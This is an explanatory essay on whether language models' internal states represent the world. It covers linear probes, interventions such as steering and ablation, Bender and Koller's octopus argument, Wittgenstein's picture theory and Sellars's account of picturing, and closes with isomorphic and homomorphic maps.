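# Do Language Models Picture the World? Internal States, Structure and Truth-Conditions

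## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with some further training. As a language model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers have found that they can read facts about the world from those lists. There is disagreement about what this finding shows. The numbers might represent the world somewhat as a map or a scale model does, by having a structure that matches the structure of what they represent. Or they might record only which words tend to occur together, and match the world because people write about the world.

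In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the names of 39,585 places to Llama-2, Meta's family of language models, and recorded the numbers that the models computed at the end of each name. A simple formula could estimate each place's latitude and longitude from those numbers alone, and it did well even on places that weren't used to fit it. Llama-2 had learned only from text. Does it therefore represent where a city such as Cairo is?

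### What a language model computes

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, which is at first the same wherever that token occurs. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to a token's list, so the list for "bank" is different after "river" than after "savings". The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. In Llama-2 it has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, depending on the size of the model. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, an activation vector fixes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's vector to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After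 "The capital of Egypt is", most of the probability should go to "Cairo".

Training usually has two stages, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. In pretraining, the network processes text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts its internal settings to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Post-training then uses sample conversations and human judgements of the model's answers to turn it into something like an assistant. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that pretraining does not penalise a false continuation if it is the most likely one, whereas in post-training a human judge can mark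 an answer down because it is false.

A training target does not fully describe what a trained network does to meet it, just as "leave more offspring" does not fully describe what an eye does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because a network learned to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. Finding out what the network does requires examining its internals.

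### How a probe works

The usual instrument is a probe, a small separate predictor that researchers fit to a model's activation vectors while leaving the model itself alone. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Imagine a toy model whose vectors have only two numbers (the vectors below are invented, and southern latitudes are negative):

| City | Activation vector | True latitude | Probe's estimate | Role |
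|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | (4, 2) | 60 | 60 | fitting |
| Cairo | (3, −1) | 30 | 30 | fitting |
| Lima | (−2, 2) | −12 | −12 | fitting |
| Rome | (3, 2) | 42 | 48 | held out |
| Nairobi | (0, −1) | −1 | −6 | held out |

The weights are fitted to the first three cities, whose latitudes equal exactly 12 times the first number plus 6 times the second. This exact match shows little, because the weights were chosen to produce it. Rome and Nairobi test the probe because they were not used in the fitting. The probe misses Rome's latitude by 6 degrees and Nairobi's by 5.

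The standard score for such a test is R-squared. It compares the probe's squared errors with those of a lazy rival that guesses the average latitude every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

The probe's squared errors add up to 36 + 25 = 61. The two true latitudes average 20.5, and each city lies 21.5 degrees from that average, so the squared distances add up to 924.5. R-squared is therefore 1 − 61/924.5, or about 0.93. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than always guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

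Testing on held-out items matters far more in real experiments than in this toy example. A probe on the largest Llama-2 model has 8,192 weights for each coordinate, which gives it ample room to memorise. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews further safeguards. One is to fit the probe again with a random label for each item. If it still scores well, it is good at memorising, and its first score shows little about the model. Linear probes tend to memorise random labels less well than more complicated probes do, which is one reason researchers like them.

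Gurnee and Tegmark's best linear probe reached an R-squared of 0.91 on held-out places. Part of that score does not require a language model, since Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, got 0.50 to 0.59 for the same places using static word embeddings. These give each word one fixed vector computed from the words it occurs with.

A deeper limitation is that the probe and the model learn separately, so the probe's success doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes learned to read a property that could not have helped the network with its task.

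### What an intervention adds

To test whether the model relies on the information, researchers change the vector partway through the computation and observe how the output changes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) defines two common ways of doing this. Steering shifts the vector along a chosen direction. Ablation sets all vectors to the same average value along that direction and leaves the rest of each vector unchanged.

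In the toy model, the probe estimates latitude along the direction (2, 1). Adding (4, 2) to Nairobi's vector raises the estimate from −6 to 54, roughly the latitude of Hamburg. Ablating the direction would bring the estimate for all five cities to 24. Both results follow from the probe's arithmetic, so they don't yet show whether the model uses the direction. To test that, we let the model continue from the altered vector and answer a question about where Nairobi is. If it now places Nairobi in northern Europe, the model uses the direction too. If it still answers "Kenya", the probe may have found a direction that the model doesn't use.

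Any large enough change to a network's internal state might disrupt its output, so a careful experiment also tries adding random vectors of the same length. In a space of thousands of dimensions, these are almost exactly at right angles to the direction being tested. In the toy example, the equivalent is (2, −4), which is as long as (4, 2) and at right angles to it. Adding it leaves the probe's estimate for Nairobi at −6.

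*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes steering a model along directions such as "above" and "below" and then asking it where an object was. The answer matched the steering in 74.3 percent of cases. This is good evidence that the model uses those directions in the setting tested, but it may not hold in others. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that an intervention that shifted answers one way after an empty prompt could shift them the opposite way in the middle of a long conversation.

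### Vehicle, content and state of affairs

Suppose the model does use the latitude direction. Saying that it represents Cairo's latitude is a further claim, and two terms from philosophy help avoid confusion about it. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a paper map, the printed lines are vehicles, and the roads and rivers of the territory are the content. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, stresses that a vehicle is a physical state with causal powers, which is why researchers can intervene on it. A vehicle need not have the properties it represents, so an activation vector could represent Cairo's latitude without being thirty degrees north of anything. As *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* complains, researchers who study neural networks often blur vehicle and content by using the word "feature" both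 for a direction inside the network and for the thing in the world that the direction goes with.

In *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) separates two problems that these terms raise. The first is what makes an internal state a representation at all, given that most states of most things are not representations. The second is what determines its content, such as why a state is about latitude and not average temperature, which correlates fairly closely with latitude.

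Contents also come in different kinds. Cairo is an object. Lying at 30 degrees north is a property, which New Orleans also has. Cairo's lying at 30 degrees north is a state of affairs, a possible arrangement of objects, properties and relations. Cairo's lying at 60 degrees north is also a state of affairs, but it does not obtain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *States of Affairs* gives the example of two dice, which can land in thirty-six ways. Each is a state of affairs whether or not the dice ever land that way. A fact, by contrast, exists only if things are that way.

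Two of the thirty-six outcomes add up to eleven: a five on the first die with a six on the second, and the reverse. They involve the same dice and numbers but pair them differently, so listing what a state of affairs involves is not enough to identify it. Using a different name for the same person or thing does not change the state of affairs. Marilyn Monroe's being an actress and Norma Jean Baker's being an actress are one state of affairs, though a person could believe the first and doubt the second.

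States of affairs matter because of truth. Objects and properties are neither true nor false. A representation can be true only if it has a truth-condition, a way things would have to be for it to be true. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and truth* (1998) gives the example that "Venus is red" is true just in case Venus is red. One can understand this without knowing the colour of Venus. Carston explains in *Truth-conditional semantics* that, on this approach, a speaker's competence is knowing, for any sentence of the language, how the world would have to be for it to be true.

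The toy example's estimate for Rome shows why a probe's result does not establish a truth-condition. The probe put Rome's latitude at 48 degrees, but the true value is 42. The model may misrepresent Rome as too far north, or its vector may be accurate and the probe's weights slightly wrong. The vector may also not be about latitude at all, in which case it cannot be wrong about it. The R-squared is the same in all three cases, so choosing between them requires a theory of what determines content.

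Calling an internal state "picture-like" means that relations among the vehicles match relations among the things they stand for, not that the model contains little images. The toy probe puts the five cities in the order Lima, Nairobi, Cairo, Rome, Oslo, which is their true order from south to north, even though two of the estimates are off. Having a higher weighted sum corresponds to lying further north. Williams explains that this resemblance is abstract, because the pattern of relations has to match but the relations themselves can be of quite different types.

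### The octopus and the limits of text

The main reason to doubt that a language model has such states is that it learns from text. A model that has received only text has had no direct contact with a city, and it is not obvious how its internal states could come to be about one. The best-known statement of this worry is a thought experiment in Bender and Koller's (2020) *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding).

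Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place, and it handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. The octopus has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it uses a phrase that B often used on similar occasions, "Cool idea, great job!", and A is satisfied. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice, but the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

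Bender and Koller conclude from this that no system could learn meaning from form alone, even in principle. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks, sounds or bytes, and meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from it to the intent, and a system trained only on form can't learn to do this because its data don't pair expressions with intents. More messages would not help the octopus, since they too would be only form. As Bender and Koller acknowledge, the argument does not extend to data that contain more than form, such as captions paired with photographs.

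The story is now a poor guide to how language models behave. When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Millière and Buckner note that leading models now reliably pass short controlled Turing tests, meaning that people who chat with them by text cannot tell them from a human. This does not refute the thesis about meaning, because such models have usually had post-training on human judgements, which arguably goes beyond form. Bender and Koller also hold that a good reply proves little, because A supplies the meaning, as she did with the compliment about the catapult.

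More important here, the thesis is about understanding words, which differs from having internal states that represent things. Williams notes the difference but holds that the octopus raises a similar problem for both. Many scientists think that the activity of some cells in a rat's brain represents places in its surroundings, yet the rat does not understand English. If the octopus overheard thousands of messages about walks between the beach, the spring and the palm grove, and formed an internal layout whose distances matched those on the island, it might still be unable to pick a coconut out of a pile of objects. The story leaves open whether that layout would represent the island.

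Many current models take images as well as text, and many can search the web, run programs or operate other software. These extra inputs do not make the worry obsolete, because they do not guarantee a connection with the world. Bender and Koller deny that a model given English text and photographs, with nothing to link the two, could learn which words go with which things. Millière and Buckner also report a view on which images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. On this view, the test is whether training selected internal states to represent it.

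Text-only models remain the clearest test because they rule out another explanation. If a model trained on satellite photographs contains something like a map of Egypt, the map may come entirely from the photographs. Anything that matches the layout of Egypt in a model trained only on text must have come from what people wrote.

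## What makes one fact a picture of another: Wittgenstein and Sellars

If a text-only model contains a layout that matches the map of Egypt, whether that layout depicts Egypt depends on what depicting something requires. *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, by the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1922), gave the classic answer that a sentence is literally a picture of reality. His account also covers scale models, musical scores and thoughts, so one can try applying it to a computer program's internal states. Wittgenstein later became one of the account's sharpest critics, and the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars rebuilt part of it to explain how animals and machines keep track of their surroundings.

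### An accident in miniature

Wittgenstein later named a newspaper report as the source of his picture theory. Thomas Macho recounts that Wittgenstein read, while serving on the Eastern Front in the First World War, that a Paris court had used dolls and little model buses to re-create a road accident. Sterrett, in *Pictures, Models and Measures*, has since located a sketch, reprinted from a 1914 Paris magazine, of a lawyer using a model bus and dolls in this way.

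In such a trial, a toy bus, a toy lorry and a doll might be placed on a strip of card that serves as the street. Each toy stands for one thing in the accident. The doll, for example, stands for a pedestrian called Mrs Blanc. Wittgenstein compares these links to feelers with which the picture touches reality. The links alone don't make a picture, because a lawyer who holds up the doll and says "this is Mrs Blanc" hasn't yet claimed anything about what happened to her.

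The claim comes from how the toys are arranged. When the lawyer puts the doll in front of the toy bus, that arrangement represents that Mrs Blanc was in front of the real bus. The same toys lying in their box represent no accident. This is why Wittgenstein holds, in remark 2.141, that a picture is a fact. The fact that the toys stand where they do depicts the accident, and the toys are only parts of that fact.

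This is hard to see in written sentences, because a line of print looks like one complicated object. Wittgenstein suggests imagining a sentence built from tables, chairs and books, whose positions express its sense. Remark 3.1432 makes the same point with the formula aRb, which means that a stands in the relation R to b, for instance that Ann loves Bo. Wittgenstein thinks the fact that "Ann" and "Bo" stand in a certain relation on the page, one on each side of "loves", expresses that Ann loves Bo. The formula as a whole is not a long name for Ann's loving Bo. If we swap the two names, the three words are the same, but the fact on the page is different and expresses a different claim. The two ways of throwing an eleven with a pair of dice differed in the same way.

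### What the picture and the accident share

A picture must have something in common with what it depicts, which Wittgenstein calls its form. The toys can stand in front of, behind and beside one another, and so can vehicles and pedestrians. A spatial picture can therefore depict anything spatial, and a coloured picture anything coloured. But a picture need not share a medium with what it depicts. On many relief maps, darker brown means higher ground, which works because shades of brown come in an order, as heights do. Every picture must at least share with reality what Wittgenstein calls logical form, which means roughly that its elements can be combined in the same ways as the things they stand for.

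In remark 4.04, Wittgenstein says that a sentence must have exactly as many distinguishable parts as the state of affairs it represents, so that both have the same "multiplicity". He refers the reader to the *Mechanics* of the German physicist Heinrich Hertz. Hertz treated one mechanical system as a model of another when both have the same number of independent coordinates and obey the same equations, whatever they are made of.

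Suppose the court cares only about the order in which the bus, the lorry and Mrs Blanc stood along the street. Three things in a row can stand in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and so can three toys. If someone glues the toy lorry to the back of the toy bus, only two orders remain, with the doll ahead of the pair or behind it. The model still has one toy for each thing, but the court cannot use it to depict the other four possible accidents, because the toys cannot be arranged in all the ways the things could.

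In remark 4.014, Wittgenstein applies the idea to pictures that look nothing like their subjects. He writes that a gramophone record, a musical thought, a score and the sound waves stand to one another in the same relation as language and the world, and that they share a logical structure. When three notes rise in pitch, each dot on the score sits higher than the last, the wiggles in the record's groove crowd closer together, and the pressure waves in the air arrive more often. Nothing in the groove is high-pitched, but each version preserves the order of the notes.

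A general rule, which Wittgenstein calls a law of projection, connects the versions of the symphony. One rule lets a musician get the symphony from the score. Another gets the symphony from the groove, and one could then write out the score by using the first rule again. He compares such a rule to a rule for translating between languages. Apparent irregularities do not stop the score from being a picture. Sharps and flats break the simple link between a note's height on the page and its pitch, but they too depict something, "only in another way".

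A probe resembles a law of projection because it is a single rule that gives a latitude for any city's vector. But the musician uses the law himself to play from the score, whereas the researcher, not the model, applies the probe.

### Sense without truth

Mrs Blanc's lawyer puts the doll in front of the bus. The bus company's lawyer moves it next to the lorry. Each arrangement depicts a definite accident, and at most one of those accidents took place. The jurors can understand both arrangements without knowing whether either is right. Wittgenstein calls what a picture represents its sense, and he holds that a picture has its sense whether it is true or false. We can find out which it is only by comparing the picture with reality.

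A false sentence still has meaning, which rules out the natural theory that a sentence gets its meaning by being linked to a fact, as a name is linked to its bearer. On that theory, a false sentence would mean nothing, because there would be no fact for it to be linked to. Wittgenstein instead links only the elements of a sentence or model to things in the world. The doll stands for Mrs Blanc and the toy bus for the bus, both of which exist. Their arrangement represents a possible situation, which need not have occurred. He writes that in a sentence we put a state of affairs together as if for the sake of experiment.

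The same mechanism explains how people understand new sentences. They know what the words stand for, and they can see from how the words are combined what would have to be the case. Wittgenstein anticipates the truth-conditional approach in remark 4.024, where he says that understanding a sentence is knowing "what is the case, if it is true". He later adds that we must settle the conditions for calling a sentence true before we can call it true, and that settling them settles the sentence's sense.

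No toy stands for the word "not". The bus company's lawyer can't deny the first account by moving the doll, because that only gives a rival account. The lawyer has to point at the first arrangement and say that it didn't happen like that. Wittgenstein's "fundamental thought" is that in language, too, words such as "not" and "and" stand for nothing. "It rained" and "it did not rain" have opposite senses, but the same reality makes one true and the other false.

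The toys also don't assert anything by themselves. The same arrangement in a shop window would depict the same kind of collision without anyone claiming that one had occurred. Wittgenstein separates depicting from asserting when he writes that a sentence shows how things stand if it is true, and says that they do stand that way. A state inside a machine might therefore depict a situation without the machine treating that situation as real.

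### Five conditions on picturing

The five conditions below are a reconstruction from Wittgenstein's remarks, as he gives no such list himself. They are worded so that they can apply to a machine as well as to a sentence.

1. **Distinct elements for distinct objects.** If the court used one doll for both Mrs Blanc and a passer-by, no arrangement could show where each of them stood.
2. **Arrangement carries content.** Combining the same elements differently must change what the picture depicts. A card reading "Accident 12" fails, even if it reliably goes with one particular accident, because nothing about how its parts fit together bears on who was where.
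3. **The elements can recombine as the objects can.** The toy lorry glued to the toy bus fails this condition.
4. **The picture can depict what does not obtain.** Mrs Blanc's shadow matches her posture closely, but it can't show a posture that she never took. The doll can.
5. **Something fixes which element stands for what.** Suppose both toy vehicles are plain wooden blocks and nobody has settled which is the bus. An arrangement then fits two different accidents equally well, and nothing in the blocks decides between them.

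A system might meet some of these conditions and not others. A thermometer has distinct readings for distinct temperatures, but no separate elements for places and temperatures that it could recombine. Magnetic letters can be recombined freely, but a jumble of them depicts nothing because nobody has settled what the letters stand for. Finding a match between a network's states and the world is therefore a first step, because the kind of match also matters.

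The list leaves out two of Wittgenstein's requirements. The first is that the objects in a fully analysed sentence are simple, meaning that they have no parts, but buses and pedestrians do have parts. The second, which soon caused problems, is that the simplest states of affairs (called "atomic facts" in the 1922 translation) are independent of one another, so the fact that one obtains implies nothing about any other.

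### Colours that exclude each other

A spot in someone's visual field cannot be red all over and blue all over at once. If "this spot is red" and "this spot is blue" described two independent states of affairs, both could obtain together. In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein held that this is logically impossible, so neither sentence could be among the simplest, and a full analysis would reveal a contradiction between them. He compared the case to physics, where a particle cannot be in two places at the same time. The philosopher Frank Ramsey objected in a 1923 review that this only moves the difficulty from colours to space and time.

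In *Some Remarks on Logical Form* (1929), Wittgenstein concluded that the analysis cannot be carried out. His argument concerns properties that come in degrees, such as brightness. Suppose a patch has two units of brightness. We might try to analyse this as "it has one unit, and it has one unit", but repeating a statement adds nothing, so this means only that the patch has one unit. If we instead distinguish the units as b′ and b″, we would have to ask which of them a patch with only one unit has, and that question is absurd. Statements of degree therefore have no simpler parts, yet they still exclude one another. For example, someone who has told us that it is eighty degrees outside will be puzzled if we ask whether it is also ninety.

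He explains the exclusion with a chair. "Brown now sits in this chair" and "Jones now sits in this chair" each try to put someone on the chair, and there is room for only one. A place in the visual field similarly has room for one colour. Ordinary logic nonetheless lets us join the two colour sentences with "and", and it provides four combinations of truth and falsehood for them:

| "The spot is red" | "The spot is blue" | Is the combination possible? |
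|---|---|---|
| true | true | no |
| true | false | yes |
| false | true | yes |
| false | false | yes |

Wittgenstein thinks that the top row should not exist, although one could keep it and mark the joint sentence false there, as logicians do with a contradiction. A notation that includes the row has a greater multiplicity than the facts do. He admits that this contradicts the view he had published a few years before.

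The problem threatens the condition on recombination because ordinary sentences about colour allow too many arrangements, whereas the glued toys allowed too few. Wittgenstein replied that we need a better notation, and proposed that numbers must enter into the simplest sentences. In his example, we lay a grid over the visual field and write a red patch as "[6–9, 3–8] R", where the intervals give the patch's extent along the two axes. He also wanted rules of syntax that would forbid the impossible combinations, though he conceded that nobody could state them until the analysis was complete.

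A defender of picturing can accept all this and give up only the claim that the simplest states of affairs are independent of one another. The picture's elements should then combine in all the ways the objects can and in no others. Physical models often meet this condition without any rules, since a doll cannot stand in two places on the card. Similarly, an activation vector has exactly one weighted sum along a probe's direction, so a single latitude direction cannot place Cairo at both 30 and 60 degrees north in the same vector. Separate directions for "red" and "blue" would not necessarily exclude each other, because a vector could lie far along both. Researchers can therefore test whether a network's states rule out what the world rules out.

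According to the editor's note in the Polish translation, *Kilka uwag o formie logicznej* (1997), Wittgenstein wrote the paper for a meeting but spoke there about generality and infinity in mathematics instead, and later called the paper worthless. Scholars disagree about how far the colour problem alone led him to abandon the system of the *Tractatus*.

### A picture does not settle its own use

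His second, deeper objection appears in the *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953 after his death. Suppose someone hears and understands the word "cube", and a drawing of a cube comes to mind. Someone else then points to a triangular prism and calls it a cube. The drawing suggests that this is wrong, but it fits the prism under some methods of projection, and nothing in the drawing rules those methods out. Adding lines to show the intended projection would not help, because those lines would be a further drawing, which could also be applied in more than one way. Rutkoff, in *Cubes, Clouds & Reading the Philosophical Investigations*, counts this separation of picture from use among the book's many "gestures of pulling-apart".

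The courtroom model depends on such conventions throughout. The doll may be nearly as tall as the toy bus, but no juror concludes that Mrs Blanc is nearly as tall as a bus, because everyone understands that only the toys' positions matter, not their sizes. Someone who didn't know the convention might take the same toys for a plan of next week's traffic.

This threatens the condition that something must fix which element stands for what. It also threatens the condition that arrangement carries content, since an arrangement has a definite content only given a way of applying it. The *Tractatus* gives a partial answer in remark 3.11, which identifies the method of projection with thinking the sense of the sentence, so that a thinker connects the signs with the world. But the book also describes a thought as a logical picture, so we can ask what determines how that picture applies. The answer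 is even less help for a machine, because it assumes a thinker who already means something by the machine's states.

Defenders of picturing usually reply that the application lies in what a system does with the picture, just as the jurors' conventions lie in how they reason about the toys. What a system does is not another picture that needs interpreting, so the regress stops. One might go further and conclude that use is enough without the picture. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) contrasts the picture theory with a view of this kind, on which an expression's meaning comes from its role in inference. Sellars accepted that view of meaning but kept picturing in his theory as well.

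### Signifying and picturing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* credits Sellars with the first explicit functionalist treatment of mental states that are about something. Such a treatment explains these states by the roles they play. Sellars explained the meaning of words in the same way. A competent speaker of English says "red" when looking at a ripe tomato, is willing to conclude from "it is red" that it is coloured, and brakes after thinking "the light is red". To say that the German word "rot" means red is to say that it has the role in German that "red" has in English. Sellars called this kind of meaning signifying.

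For Sellars, "means" does not name a relation between a word and a thing. Koons and Sachs (2022), in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy*, trace this to his belief that only particular, concrete things exist. If "red" got its meaning from a relation to redness, then redness would have to exist as an abstract object, in addition to red tomatoes and red lights.

Rules of use alone, however, don't explain how words can be about things. Chess has strict rules too, and nobody thinks a bishop is about anything. Something must connect a language with the things its speakers talk about, so that the world constrains them when they get things wrong. Sachs (2018), in *In Defense of Picturing*, calls this constraint "cognitive friction". Sellars proposes that picturing supplies it. Picturing is a natural relation between two sets of things, each with its own internal relations.

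Sellars explains how a sentence can picture by setting its meaning aside and treating it as an object or event in nature, such as some ink marks or a noise, with causes and effects. We could write "The red tomato is on the brown table" without any word for "red", "brown" or "on", by printing "tomato" in bold above "table" in italics. Being bold is a way for the word "tomato" to be, just as being red is a way for a tomato to be; the bold type is not a name for redness. Likewise, the word's position above "table" replaces the word "on". This follows Wittgenstein's idea that the relation between the names, not a further name, represents the relation between the things.

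Sellars liked to use maps as examples. The size of a circle on a map can show the population of Urbana, Illinois, and its position can show Urbana's distance and direction from Chicago. Sellars drew partly on the work of the psychologist Edward Tolman, who argued in the 1940s, from experiments on rats in mazes, that rewarded associations could not fully explain how the rats learned. The rats seemed to carry a map-like model of their surroundings, which they tested and revised as they went. Sachs (2021), in *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons*, argues that Tolman's work shaped Sellars's early thinking about the mind, and that his later account of picturing was strongly influenced by cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback.

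In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein held that a sentence can be true or false only because it is a picture. Sellars, by contrast, held that picturing is a relation to the world but truth is not, and that pictures, like maps, are more or less adequate. Showing that a network contains a good Sellarsian picture therefore does not show that its states mean anything in the way sentences do.

### The robot and its tape

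Sellars introduced picturing in a 1960 lecture, "Being and Being Known", by describing a robot of the future. The robot sends out high-frequency radiation and picks up the reflections, which vary with the layout of its surroundings. As it wanders about, it prints what it detects on an internal tape, in something like sentences. Sellars puts "sentences", "observations" and "inferences" in scare quotes because he wants to describe the machine without assuming that it understands anything.

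The robot also generalises from its readings. If several entries on the tape record lightning at one place and time with thunder a little further off and a little later, and no entry records lightning with silence, the robot prints the general entry "Whenever lightning, then thunder." Its wiring cancels the generalisation if it makes a contrary observation. The tape also contains standing resolutions of the form "Whenever I am in circumstances C, I shall do A." When the robot prints "I shall now do A", it does A. As the robot moves around, the tape comes to hold an increasingly detailed picture of its surroundings.

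Sellars writes that the tape does not picture anything "merely by virtue of being patterns on the tape". He borrows Wittgenstein's phrase "method of projection" to describe the mechanical process by which the rest of the robot adds to the patterns, scans them and responds to them. He also reuses Wittgenstein's example of a gramophone record, whose groove pictures the music only given the procedures for making and playing records. The *Tractatus* emphasized a rule by which someone could get from the groove to the symphony, while Sellars emphasizes the needle and recording equipment that actually connect them.

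Koons and Sachs explain why Sellars needs this machinery. If we write items A1, A2, A3 in one column and B1, B2, B3 in another, pairing A1 with B1 looks natural only because of the numbers we added. As two static collections, the items can be paired in a great many ways, a point that can be stated exactly in mathematics. The robot's behaviour singles out one pairing. When an entry leads the robot to turn left at a certain wall, the entry is paired with that wall rather than with another object that would fit the pattern equally well.

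This is the most promising answer so far to the objection from the *Investigations*, and it needs no inner reader. It is less clear how the robot's tape can depict something that isn't the case, because Sellars requires the objects pictured to cause the picture. Suppose a sheet of metal deflects the robot's signal, and the robot records a wall where there is only open floor. The metal caused the entry, but the entry is not a good picture of the metal. The entry is presumably about a wall because the robot now steers around the empty floor as it steers around real walls. Misrepresentation therefore has to depend on how the robot uses its entries as well as on what caused them.

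Koons and Sachs illustrate errors of this kind with a traveller called Isabella. Her inner map places Chicago south of Urbana, when it lies to the north, so she drives south and does not arrive. The representation "I am in Chicago" does not occur in her when, according to the map, it should, and this gives her a practical reason to revise the map. The same goes for someone who believes that a match will light after being dipped in water.

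### Whether picturing earns its place

Many philosophers who otherwise follow Sellars have rejected picturing. One objection is that pictures are called correct or incorrect, but picturing is supposed to be a natural relation, and natural relations only hold or don't hold. The moon's orbiting the earth, for example, is neither correct nor incorrect. Sellars raised this objection himself and replied that rules produce regularities in behaviour. People train children to say "red" only in response to red things, which produces a regularity that one can describe without mentioning any rule. In his view, such regularities make up the picturing relation.

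But if a picture is correct when it conforms to the regularities that our linguistic rules produce, it is hard to see how picturing could constrain those rules from outside. Koons and Sachs grant that nobody can step outside their own concepts to compare the picture with the bare world. They answer that a bad picture still has noticeable effects, since people who act on it fail, as Isabella does. This reasonably explains why travellers and animals improve their maps. It works because they have goals that the world can frustrate.

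The answer is less straightforward for a language model, since pretraining tests it only against what people wrote. People mostly write that Chicago is north of Urbana, so pretraining would usually favor the truth, but it would favor a widely repeated mistake just as strongly.

The other main criticism is that picturing is a "fifth wheel", because once we know a state's role in inference, saying that it also pictures something adds nothing. Jay Rosenberg defended picturing in 1974, gave it up for much of his career, and then came back to it. *'We pragmatists mourn Sellars as a Lost Leader'* (Sachs 2018) recounts that Richard Rorty, a committed Sellarsian for some twenty years, began to break with Sellars by criticising Rosenberg's defence. John McDowell's work suggests another way to do without picturing. He holds that thoughts are already related to the world just by being about it, and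 if that is right, there is no gap for picturing to fill.

Koons and Sachs reply that inferential role explains why a thought has content at all, while picturing explains why that content is empirical, meaning that its correctness depends on how things are. They add that picturing makes better sense of animals. A rabbit makes no assertions and cannot give reasons, yet it finds its way from the berries to its burrow, and it seems right to say that it represents where they are. Responding to things is not enough for representation, since a piece of iron responds to water by rusting and represents nothing. The rabbit's states also lead to one another and to action, so that smelling a fox at one spot sends it home by a different route.

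Suppose two robots have the same wiring and the same resolutions, and their tapes differ only in where they place the charging station. One tape places it correctly, and the other places it at the opposite end of the building. Each robot consults its tape and follows the same rules, but one recharges and the other runs down. Because the rules are the same, they can't explain the difference. The explanation has to mention the fit between each tape and the building. Picturing therefore helps explain why one robot succeeds and the other fails, though this doesn't prove that picturing is needed for meaning.

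Sachs defends picturing by tying it to neuroscience, presenting it as a theory of the non-linguistic representations that animals use to find their way about. He draws in particular on predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts its inner models when the predictions fail. On his reading, cognitive systems "learn to picture better by predicting better". This may not apply directly to language models, even though their pretraining consists entirely of prediction. The brain in Sachs's account predicts signals from a body that moves about in the world and uses the predictions to steer that body, whereas a language model in pretraining predicts existing text that its output does not change.

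Sachs also concedes that picturing "cannot do all of the philosophical work that Sellars had hoped". In the version of predictive processing he favours, an animal's inner models serve its needs and leave out whatever is irrelevant to those needs, so they may not match the structure of the environment as thoroughly as Sellars had in mind. A rabbit's map could be accurate about distances to cover and badly wrong about everything on the far side of the road. If such a map still counts as a picture, it need match the territory only in the respects that the animal relies on. To identify those respects, one has to find out how the animal uses the map, because comparing it with the territory doesn't reveal them.

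## Structure-preserving maps and the objection that they exist everywhere

A rabbit's inner map can match its surroundings in some respects and not in others. Mathematics has exact definitions of full and partial matches, and many philosophers have used them to explain how an inner state could depict anything. But under these definitions, such matches are very easy to find.

### Two maps of four towns

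Suppose four towns lie along a valley that runs from south to north. One mapmaker prints a dot for each town at a scale of two kilometres to the centimetre. Another uses a machine that can only place dots 1, 4 or 7 centimetres up the page, so two towns have to share a dot.

| Town | Distance north of the bridge | Height on the detailed map | Height on the cheap map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 km | 1 cm | 1 cm |
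| Birch | 3 km | 1.5 cm | 1 cm |
| Cress | 8 km | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| Dill | 14 km | 7 cm | 7 cm |

Let R be the relation "at least as far north as" among the towns, and S the relation "at least as high as" among the dots. Write f(x) for the dot that goes with town x. On the detailed map, f pairs towns and dots one to one with none left over, and for any two towns x and y:

R(x, y) if and only if S(f(x), f(y))

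A function that meets both requirements is an isomorphism. The cheap map does not give us one. Alder and Birch share a dot, and that dot is at least as high as itself, but Alder is not at least as far north as Birch. The cheap map meets only a weaker condition:

if R(x, y), then S(f(x), f(y))

This makes it a homomorphism, which may send several towns to one dot and leave some dots unused. We can still tell from the map that Cress lies further north than Birch, because Cress's dot is higher. When two towns share a dot, the map doesn't show whether one is further north.

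Philosophers don't all use the word in the same way. Shea (2018), in *Structural Correspondence*, a chapter of his book on representation in cognitive science, keeps the "if and only if" but lets several vehicles correspond to one thing in the world. His function also runs from the vehicles to the world rather than the reverse.

Neither term means anything until we say which relations the function has to preserve. *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (Isaac, 2019) compares a topographic map, which preserves distances, with the map of the London Underground, which preserves only the connections between stations and the lines they belong to. Likewise, a map of the valley with dots at 1, 2, 3 and 4 centimetres would be isomorphic to the valley with respect to the order of its towns but not the distances between them.

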